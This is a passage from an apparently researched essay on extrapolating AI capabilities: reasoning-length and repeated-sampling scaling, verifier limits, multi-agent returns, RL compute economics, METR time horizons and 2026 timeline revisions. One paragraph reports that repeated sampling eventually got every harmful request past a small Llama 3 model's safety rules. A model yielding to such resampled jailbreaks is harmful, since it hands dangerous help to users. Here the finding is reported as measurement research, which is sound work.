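The bend is as hard to see in advance here as in RL. If a model scores 50 percent at 10,000 tokens and its score is rising there at a rate of 15 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, a straight line and a standard S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent differ by only 0.4 points at 100,000 tokens, but by 9 points at 10 million.

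Practical limits can stop performance from improving before it reaches its ceiling. *s1* (2025) compared ways of controlling how long a model reasons and found that each one eventually stopped improving performance, failed to control the length, or reached the limit on how much text the model can handle.

### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Accuracy sometimes falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern that a rising straight line or S-curve cannot represent. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to provoke this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model must count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant sentences about probabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right without extended reasoning and 85 to 90 percent right with it.

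The team varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for a given amount of reasoning. In the natural setup, they collected five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the short and long ones. The most dramatic result appeared only in the natural setup, where DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent on prompts with five distracting sentences. That setup gives weaker evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, because a model probably writes more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. The controlled setup avoids this problem, and its results were more mixed. When the distraction was program code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80 percent, while that of OpenAI's o3 improved as it reasoned for longer.

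One objection to Gema and colleagues' results is that they chose tasks on which longer reasoning would go wrong. They found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Longer reasoning led some models to rely less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this.

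Later work suggests that distraction also matters outside puzzles designed to distract. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) again sorted answers by length, this time on four benchmarks. With clean prompts, longer answers did better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. With misleading material added, longer answers did worse on all four, for every model tested. The sorting has the same weakness as before, but the difference between clean and cluttered prompts is still informative. An AI agent that collects documents as it works will often have a cluttered prompt, so a curve measured on clean exam questions may overstate the agent's gains from longer reasoning.

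*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) estimates that extra reasoning starts to hurt at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), which covers more recent reasoning models, separates reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. A model that learned to stop in time would lose no accuracy on easy problems, so the shape of the accuracy curve at high token budgets depends on the stopping rule as well as on how well the model reasons.

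### Larger problems and the collapse on puzzles

Forecasters also want to know how large a problem a model can handle. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on solutions from its R1 model. The tests used four kinds of problem with an adjustable size n: adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets match, deciding whether a string of n digits contains an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list of n. Each model attempted 100 problems at each size, up to n = 500.

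The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with size:

P(n) = P∞ + (P₀ − P∞)·e^(−n/ν)

P₀ is the chance of success on the smallest imaginable problem, and P∞ is the chance of success approached as problems become very large. On yes-or-no questions, P∞ can be as high as the chance of guessing correctly. The decay scale, ν, is the problem size over which success drops off. Compounding mistakes would produce such an exponential, since a model with accuracy p per step gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ, which equals e^(−n/ν) when ν = −1/ln p.

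On addition, ν was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. If P∞ is negligible, the error rate per number fell from 3.7 percent to about 0.3 percent. Across the five models, ν grew as N^0.69, with a 95 percent range of 0.53 to 0.85 for the exponent. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the manageable size by 1.6, and handling sums ten times as long takes about 28 times the parameters (15 to 77 times across the exponent's range). On the other three tasks, ν also grew less than proportionally with the number of parameters.

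Correct solutions got longer as problems grew, but at a given problem size Laber and colleagues found no clear link between model size and solution length. Excluding attention, a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOPs per token, so a solution from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 47 times as much compute as one of the same length from the smallest model.

These results may not hold for other models. All five models learned to reason from R1's solutions, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen-based models used about 800,000 of them. The models may have copied the length of R1's solutions, which would hide any ability of larger models to reason more briefly. The length comparison also covers only correct answers, and a weak model may solve mainly the problems that need less work. Laber's team cut off any solution at 75,000 tokens and counted it as wrong,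 so part of the decline may come from unfinished answers. A model that can run code could also add 500 numbers with a short program instead of one by one.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used a similar design to reach a stronger conclusion, that reasoning delays the collapse in accuracy on harder problems without removing the underlying limitation. It compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, on puzzles that get harder as the researchers add pieces. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

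Such a collapse may reveal little about reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, moving a tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right at every tower size would solve 77 percent of eight-disk puzzles, 36 percent of ten-disk puzzles and under 2 percent of twelve-disk puzzles.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution, that some answers were too long for the models to write out, and that a solution's length is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. At five tokens a move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi needs more than 160,000 tokens. These objections explain some of the zero scores, and compounding mistakes can explain others even with no limit on length. Both explanations give forecasters reason to fit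 accuracy per step instead of treating the puzzle size at which scores reach zero as a fixed barrier.

Later systems have also overcome the limits of a single answer by dividing the work and running code. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, which had been an open question for about 90 years. The agents that found the proof wrote about 130 billion tokens.

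### Random mistakes and repeated ones

The benefit of sampling more answers depends on whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and split the error into a consistent part (squared bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led models to reason for longer. When answers to the same question were divided by length, variance's share was also larger in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

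For an extrapolation, this split matters because averaging removes only the variance. With squared errors and n independent answers,

error = bias² + variance/n

If three-quarters of a model's error is variance, averaging its answers can remove at most that three-quarters, however many samples are taken. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining answers lowers the share of error that comes from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. If that trend holds, repeated sampling will remain useful on hard problems as models grow. Averaging doesn't help when a model has to act once and cannot undo the action.

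### From one problem to a whole benchmark

With a reliable checker, a model needs only one correct attempt to solve a problem, even if most of its attempts fail. If each of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all fail decreases exponentially with k. At p = 10 percent, it falls from 35 percent after ten attempts to 0.003 percent after a hundred.

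Whole benchmarks improve far more slowly. Brown and colleagues had models attempt each problem in mathematics and programming up to 10,000 times. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of a set of contest programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1 percent with 10,000. On most tasks, −log(pass@k) fell roughly as a power of k, where pass@k is the share of problems solved within k attempts, though the fit for a set of formal proofs was visibly poor. Models from the same family had curves with similar slopes, shifted sideways. If a successor follows that pattern, a forecaster could estimate its whole curve from a few attempts per problem.

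With repeated attempts, the chance of failing a given problem falls exponentially, but the share of all problems left unsolved falls as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the distribution of problem difficulty. Let p be a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all problems with p well above 1/k and almost none with p well below it, so the unsolved share is close to the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the unsolved share falls as 1/k^b.

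More exactly, if the density of problems near p = 0 is C·p^(b−1), then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)/k^b

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is known. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a benchmark can follow the power law at large k only if its hardest problems are spread in this way.

The forecast therefore depends on the problems a forecaster knows least about. The table compares two invented benchmarks. In the first, the density is 0.3/p^0.7 down to zero, so b is 0.3 and each tenfold increase in attempts eventually halves the unsolved share. The second is identical, except that the model can never solve the problems that have p below 0.1 percent in the first.

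| Attempts per problem | Power law continues | Hardest problems impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| 100 | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | 87.4% |

Someone who stopped at 100 attempts could not tell the two benchmarks apart, but with more attempts the first would approach 100 percent and the second would not improve. Both extremes occur in real data. The Pythia models in Brown's study solved none of the contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer's team examined attempts to make models break their safety rules. Against one small Llama 3 model, every harmful request succeeded within the sampling budget. Because none of the requests was very hard, the curve rose faster than any power law.

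Schaeffer's team therefore fits the distribution of p and calculates pass@k from it. On artificial data that followed a power law, this cut the relative error in the estimated exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve. The team still cannot observe how p is distributed below one divided by the number of attempts, so the shape of the fitted distribution there is an assumption. The table shows how much the results can depend on that assumption.

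### Without a reliable checker

A user gets the full benefit of a high pass@k only if something can pick out the right attempt. A program can do this for proofs in a language such as Lean, but when a mathematics problem has only a numerical answer, the user must choose among conflicting attempts. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark from 100 to 10,000, pass@k rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. When they chose one final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

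Majority voting stops improving because, as votes accumulate, the winner becomes the answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one, which may be far below pass@k.

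A checker that makes occasional mistakes also limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user keeps the first solution it accepts. That solution is correct with probability

p/(p + (1 − p)f)

If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 92 percent chance of being correct on a problem that the model solves in one attempt out of ten, but only a 9 percent chance on one that it solves in one out of a thousand. Extra attempts make it likelier that the checker accepts something, but they don't change these percentages, so most of the answers it accepts on the hardest problems are wrong. A forecast based on repeated sampling should therefore apply much better to proofs and well-tested programs, which can be checked more reliably, than to essays or research plans.

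### Returns to parallel agents

Agents that communicate can build on each other's partial results instead of only making separate attempts, but the returns from adding agents also usually diminish. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), going from one agent to sixteen raised a small Qwen model's score from 38.1 to 65.3 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the gains stopped after eight agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, in which scores rose with diminishing returns as teams grew from one agent to a hundred. It also describes earlier work with over a thousand agents that found an S-shaped curve.

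*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that adding agents improved performance only up to a point, after which repeated information and conflicting lines of argument reduced it. On tests of abstract algebra and formal logic, adding agents lowered performance from the start.

How agents are organized affects the curve as much as how many there are. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), enlarging one team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four tasks tested, so a forecaster extending that curve would have predicted decline. But ten separate teams of ten, with only the best team's result counted, beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. Across twelve tasks, the advantage of such teams over the same number of independent agents grew from 10 percent with ten agents in total to 27 percent with a hundred. On one task,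 formalizing a difficult piece of mathematics, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best team scored 54.8.

Performance can still plateau when agents are better organized. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents in parallel on open-ended optimization problems. On one problem, they beat a single agent by 21 percent, but their best score improved by only 1.2 percent over the second half of the budget. Such plateaus occurred even when agents could communicate.

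In October 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam used results of this kind to argue against forecasts in which millions of AI researchers rapidly improve AI itself. He ranks returns from strongest to weakest as linear, power-law, logarithmic, and flattening faster than a logarithm. If returns follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. He thinks the clearest evidence from large teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. But one 2026 forecasting model he cites assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

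Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same gain. Going from one agent to 100 adds two such gains, and going from 100 to a billion adds only seven more. Naam accepts that many agents can solve many separate problems faster, but he doubts that they can solve much harder problems. He says he will revise this view as better data arrive.

The argument's weak point is its unit of output. A score capped at 100 flattens near the top, whatever happens to the underlying ability, and nobody knows how ten points on a benchmark translate into research progress. The team experiments also suggest that returns depend on coordination methods that researchers are still improving. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that forecasting the pace of research in general requires knowing how fast the ability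 to use more effort at once is growing, as well as how much effort there is.

The Navier–Stokes proof, the most striking achievement of a large team of agents so far, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. Nearly 100 agents had earlier taken about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. The two results concern different problems, so they should not be read as points on one curve, and *Avalon-M1* notes that nobody tried a single agent.

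Factors other than the number of agents also contributed to the result. OpenAI used an unreleased model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. Staff moved agents over from other famous problems once this one looked promising, gave them the earlier result, and passed insights between groups. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof also relied heavily on a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two researchers using various AI models had reached a computer-checked result on a closely related problem by 22 August, before OpenAI's effort began.

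The proof shows that a large team of agents can solve at least one of the hardest problems, but it doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents added. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same problems with 1, 100 and 10,000 agents. Even if the extra agents added only speed, that would matter for a forecast that gives a date. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take a single agent about a hundred years.

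## Turning compute returns into dated forecasts

To turn the curves for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference into dates, a forecaster has to add how fast each kind of compute will grow. If a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows g-fold a year, then

points gained per year = b·log₁₀(g·a)

Here a is algorithmic progress, the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given score each year. Setting a to 1 assumes that training methods never improve.

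The formula holds only while developers can pay for the growth and models can still gain points on the test. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which means cost-effectiveness grew roughly 1.5-fold a year. In 2025, the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The remaining factor of 2.7 a year has to come mostly from bigger budgets, and after five years at that rate, the largest runs would cost more than 100 times as much.

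### When RL compute catches up

In May 2025, Epoch AI used growth rates of this kind to forecast a slowdown. OpenAI had said that it trained o3 with ten times the compute (almost certainly meaning RL compute) of o1, and it had released o3 four months after o1. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold a year. That can't last long, because RL compute is part of total training compute, which was growing only fourfold a year.

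How soon the two meet depends on where RL compute started. OpenAI has not published a figure for o1, so Epoch looked at DeepSeek-R1, which had similar scores. It put R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 20 percent of the pretraining compute. (Khatri's team cite a much lower share, 3.75 percent, for the related R1-Zero.) The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Counting in powers of ten, RL compute had 2.2 to make up and was gaining 3 a year against the frontier's 0.6:

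2.2/(3 − 0.6) ≈ 0.9 years

A starting point ten times lower would delay the meeting by only five months, so the conclusion that it was about a year away doesn't depend much on the guess about R1.

Once RL compute catches up with total training compute, it can grow only about fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase still adds the same number of points, yearly gains from RL compute fall to a fifth of their previous size. Epoch concluded only that progress in reasoning models might slow. Growth could stall earlier if labs ran out of suitable problems, or if the experiments needed to find a good recipe took far more compute than the final run. Progress could also stay fast if most of it had come from better data and algorithms.

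### Ord's exchange rate

Six months later, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, estimated how much the extra RL compute improved performance. Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME against RL compute and against inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. A later chart for o1 and o3 shows the score rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

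A tenfold increase in inference compute therefore added about 30 points, while a tenfold increase in RL compute added about 15. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. At Epoch's growth rates, that increase in RL compute would take 16 months if it grew a thousandfold a year, but 6.6 years if it grew fourfold a year.

The early gains were nearly free because RL started so small. If RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten multiplies the total by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r):

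| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity (the third row) in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap. Inference would then be the main way to turn compute into better answers, and developers pay for inference on every question.

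He also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match a jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier work put the equivalent at 1,000 times the inference compute, so he arrived at 1,000,000 times the RL compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of the one that trained it.

The twofold difference in slope also holds in log-odds, which allow for the flattening near 0 and 100 percent. A hundredfold increase in compute adds 2.8 to the log-odds for inference and 1.4 for RL. But the evidence is thin. The training curves all come from OpenAI, cover one kind of mathematics test, and omit the absolute amounts of compute. Ord's other comparisons are between finished models. On two benchmarks GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens, which fits his rate if GPT-5 had ten times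 the RL compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did, and the models may differ in many other ways. The evidence for the factor of a million is weaker still, because that figure is the product of several rough ratios, one of them from a study of board games.

The rate also applies to only one training recipe. Khatri's team found that changes such as longer solutions can raise the ceiling of the RL curve, and a forecast based only on RL compute leaves out the effect of those changes.

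### Cheaper answers and better recipes

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepted Ord's framework but thought Ord had underestimated how fast costs fall. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Denain estimated that the inference cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a result that needs 100 times as much inference as a user can afford today would become affordable on the same budget in two to three years.

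Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the rate for other tests and score levels ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch was unsure they would last. These are prices per token, so they don't reflect any increase in the number of tokens a model writes before it answers. For reasoning models, the cost of a correct answer is a better guide. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate in which that cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. At those rates, a hundredfold saving would take about 17 months on MATH 500 and about four years on AIME 2024.

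Reasoning models are the best example of something a fixed-recipe law misses. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Its researchers fitted a sigmoid of score against pretraining compute to OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the multiple was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

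The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built from. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so a forecaster who extended the pretraining curve in 2024 would have predicted the reasoning models' gains roughly 20 months too late.

This figure combines gains from training with gains from longer reasoning. Epoch's researchers compared versions of Anthropic's Claude with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to each. Ord attributes most of it to longer reasoning. Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as not thinking, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Pairing the models also required guessing which model a developer started from. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed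 essentially no improvement.

### What happened through 2026

The first large increases in RL did not produce a leap in progress, which fits Ord's view that returns are modest. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially in programming. By August he judged progress to be somewhat faster than before, perhaps by 50 percent, but without any very large jumps.

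The expected slowdown is hard to see in 2026's results, at least in mathematics. In October, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, along with many others. *AI #189*, by the blogger Zvi, puts the average at three hours of compute per question on OpenAI's Pro setting. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The computer-checked proof ran to 17.4 million lines until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 (Zvi, *AI #196*). With these results and the Navier–Stokes proof, AI had by December 2026 settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations.

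None of this shows that Ord's exchange rate was wrong. Developers do not publish their RL compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether its growth slowed as he predicted. The Navier–Stokes agents used inference on an enormous scale, which is where Ord expected progress to come from. His broader worry, that the field might be losing the ability to turn compute into more intelligence, looks much weaker. Capabilities kept rising, whether because of better recipes, better pretraining, or RL that helped more on hard problems than the AIME charts implied.

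A forecast made without a compute curve did better on mathematics. In 2025, an Epoch AI essay argued that RL works best where answers are easy to check, and that computers can check proofs. It gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would outdo any human mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements, with 30 days for each. Nobody has run that exact contest, but with a year to go the forecast looks cautious. The essay also predicted that AI would not automate AI research from end to end within a few years, because much of that work needs slow feedback from experiments.

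### Extending the length of tasks

A dated forecast also needs a scale on which scores can keep rising. After o3 scored 88 percent on AIME, only 12 points remained, fewer than the next tenfold increase in RL compute would have added at Ord's rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and that scale has no obvious maximum.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results:

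P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

t is the human time for a task, σ is the standard sigmoid and β is the steepness. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, in human hours, and has little to do with how long the model itself works.

The horizons have risen in a roughly straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, so their doubling time has been roughly constant. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and because fitting one to only its early part can give widely different ceilings. Since the line is plotted against date, extending it doesn't require a figure for compute, but it does assume that whatever produced the past doublings, including growth in compute and the switch to RL, will continue at the same combined pace.

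A forecaster could use a date on that line without putting much trust in any single horizon estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Models soon became too capable for the existing task suite, and since May METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

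The estimated doubling time is more robust than the time horizons themselves, but it also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) replaced some tasks and added longer ones, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how human completion times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time would also be wrong, but this bias remains untested.

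A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model family improving steadily would have seemed to speed up while its time horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes.

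To see how much this matters for a date, suppose that a model reached a horizon of 16 hours on 1 May 2026, and that the forecast is for a year of work, 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or just under seven doublings:

| Doubling time | Basis | A year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's revised tasks, since 2024 | January 2028 |
| 109 days | METR's earlier tasks, since 2024 | May 2028 |
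| 135 days | Greenblatt's figure for 2025 | November 2028 |
| 210 days | Greenblatt's long-run figure | May 2030 |

Changing only the set of test questions moves the forecast date by four and a half months, and changing the historical period moves it by more than two years. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon moves it by three and a half months at the fastest rate.

The straight line is also an assumption. If the first doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the formula gives a horizon of one year of work in August 2027 and an infinite horizon in October 2028. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, regard uncertainty about the trend's shape as one of the two major weaknesses of their original method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that people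 disagree strongly about how far the trend should curve upwards. The forecasters are also unsure which horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the programmers it already assists.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can score them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, used longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but judgment lagged behind coding. AI models also designed evaluations, and METR staff considered none of them useful.

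Figures from inside Google and OpenAI suggest a larger gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmarks imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, every date in the table's first row would be about 15 months later. Naam thinks the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

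OpenAI's own summary, *Research acceleration*, gives a different impression of the same workplace. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so at that low level of reliability the horizon had more than doubled in seven months. The two findings can both be true, because long tasks were quickly becoming possible while short ones still failed too often to leave unsupervised. Forecasters therefore have to state which level of reliability they mean.

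### Indices and the speed-up at Anthropic

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so new tests can measure progress once models master the old ones. Much as with IQ, the statistical model behind the scale determines its spacing. Extrapolating the ECI trend assumes that a point means the same at 160 as at 120, and that benchmark scores track useful ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the second assumption on tasks from Epoch's staff. The two models had the highest ECI scores, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

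Forecasters also convert the index into time horizons. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, the 80 percent horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used a similar conversion to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, well beyond what METR's suite could then measure. Such an estimate assumes that both the conversion and the trend continue to hold beyond the measured range.

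The most influential forecast of the autumn used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company concluded that since October 2025 its models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In the formula above, a had risen while g had not.

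Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the researchers' own reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The measured rate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the acceleration is clear only when the calculation includes models Anthropic has not released. Naam points out that some of the company's rise was catching up with competitors. He also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of it. That needn't contradict METR, since a lab can spend more on experiments and staff without enlarging its training runs any faster.

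Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic complained that METR's report "is missing too much", and that METR's own Ajeya Cotra called for far more concrete evidence.

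### The shortened timelines

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. AI would reach this milestone roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish member, had given a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

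In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his median forecast for an earlier milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid 2028.

METR's report was the largest single reason for the November change, so the forecast assumes that METR is right about the acceleration and its cause. Eli Lifland's previous median was around 2030. If about three and a half years of work remained at the old pace, working twice as fast would finish it only in the second half of 2028. To reach the milestone in 2027, the acceleration has to keep growing, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next and no bottleneck in compute, data or experiments. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

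Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He notes that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date a lot.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still steered or contributed to about 88 percent of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major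 factor in recent gains. The company's account may therefore be shifting.

Two leading developers with capable coding agents reported quite different effects on their pace of progress, although their figures do not directly contradict each other because the labs use different indices and count different models. A forecast that applies Anthropic's acceleration to the whole field and assumes it will grow relies on one year of data from one company.

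## Testing a forecast against results

Forecasters can test the method behind a forecast about 2027 before the results are in. They withhold some known results, predict them from the rest and measure the errors. A bad method can do well in such a backtest if the withheld results are too easy to predict.

### Why a good fit is not a test

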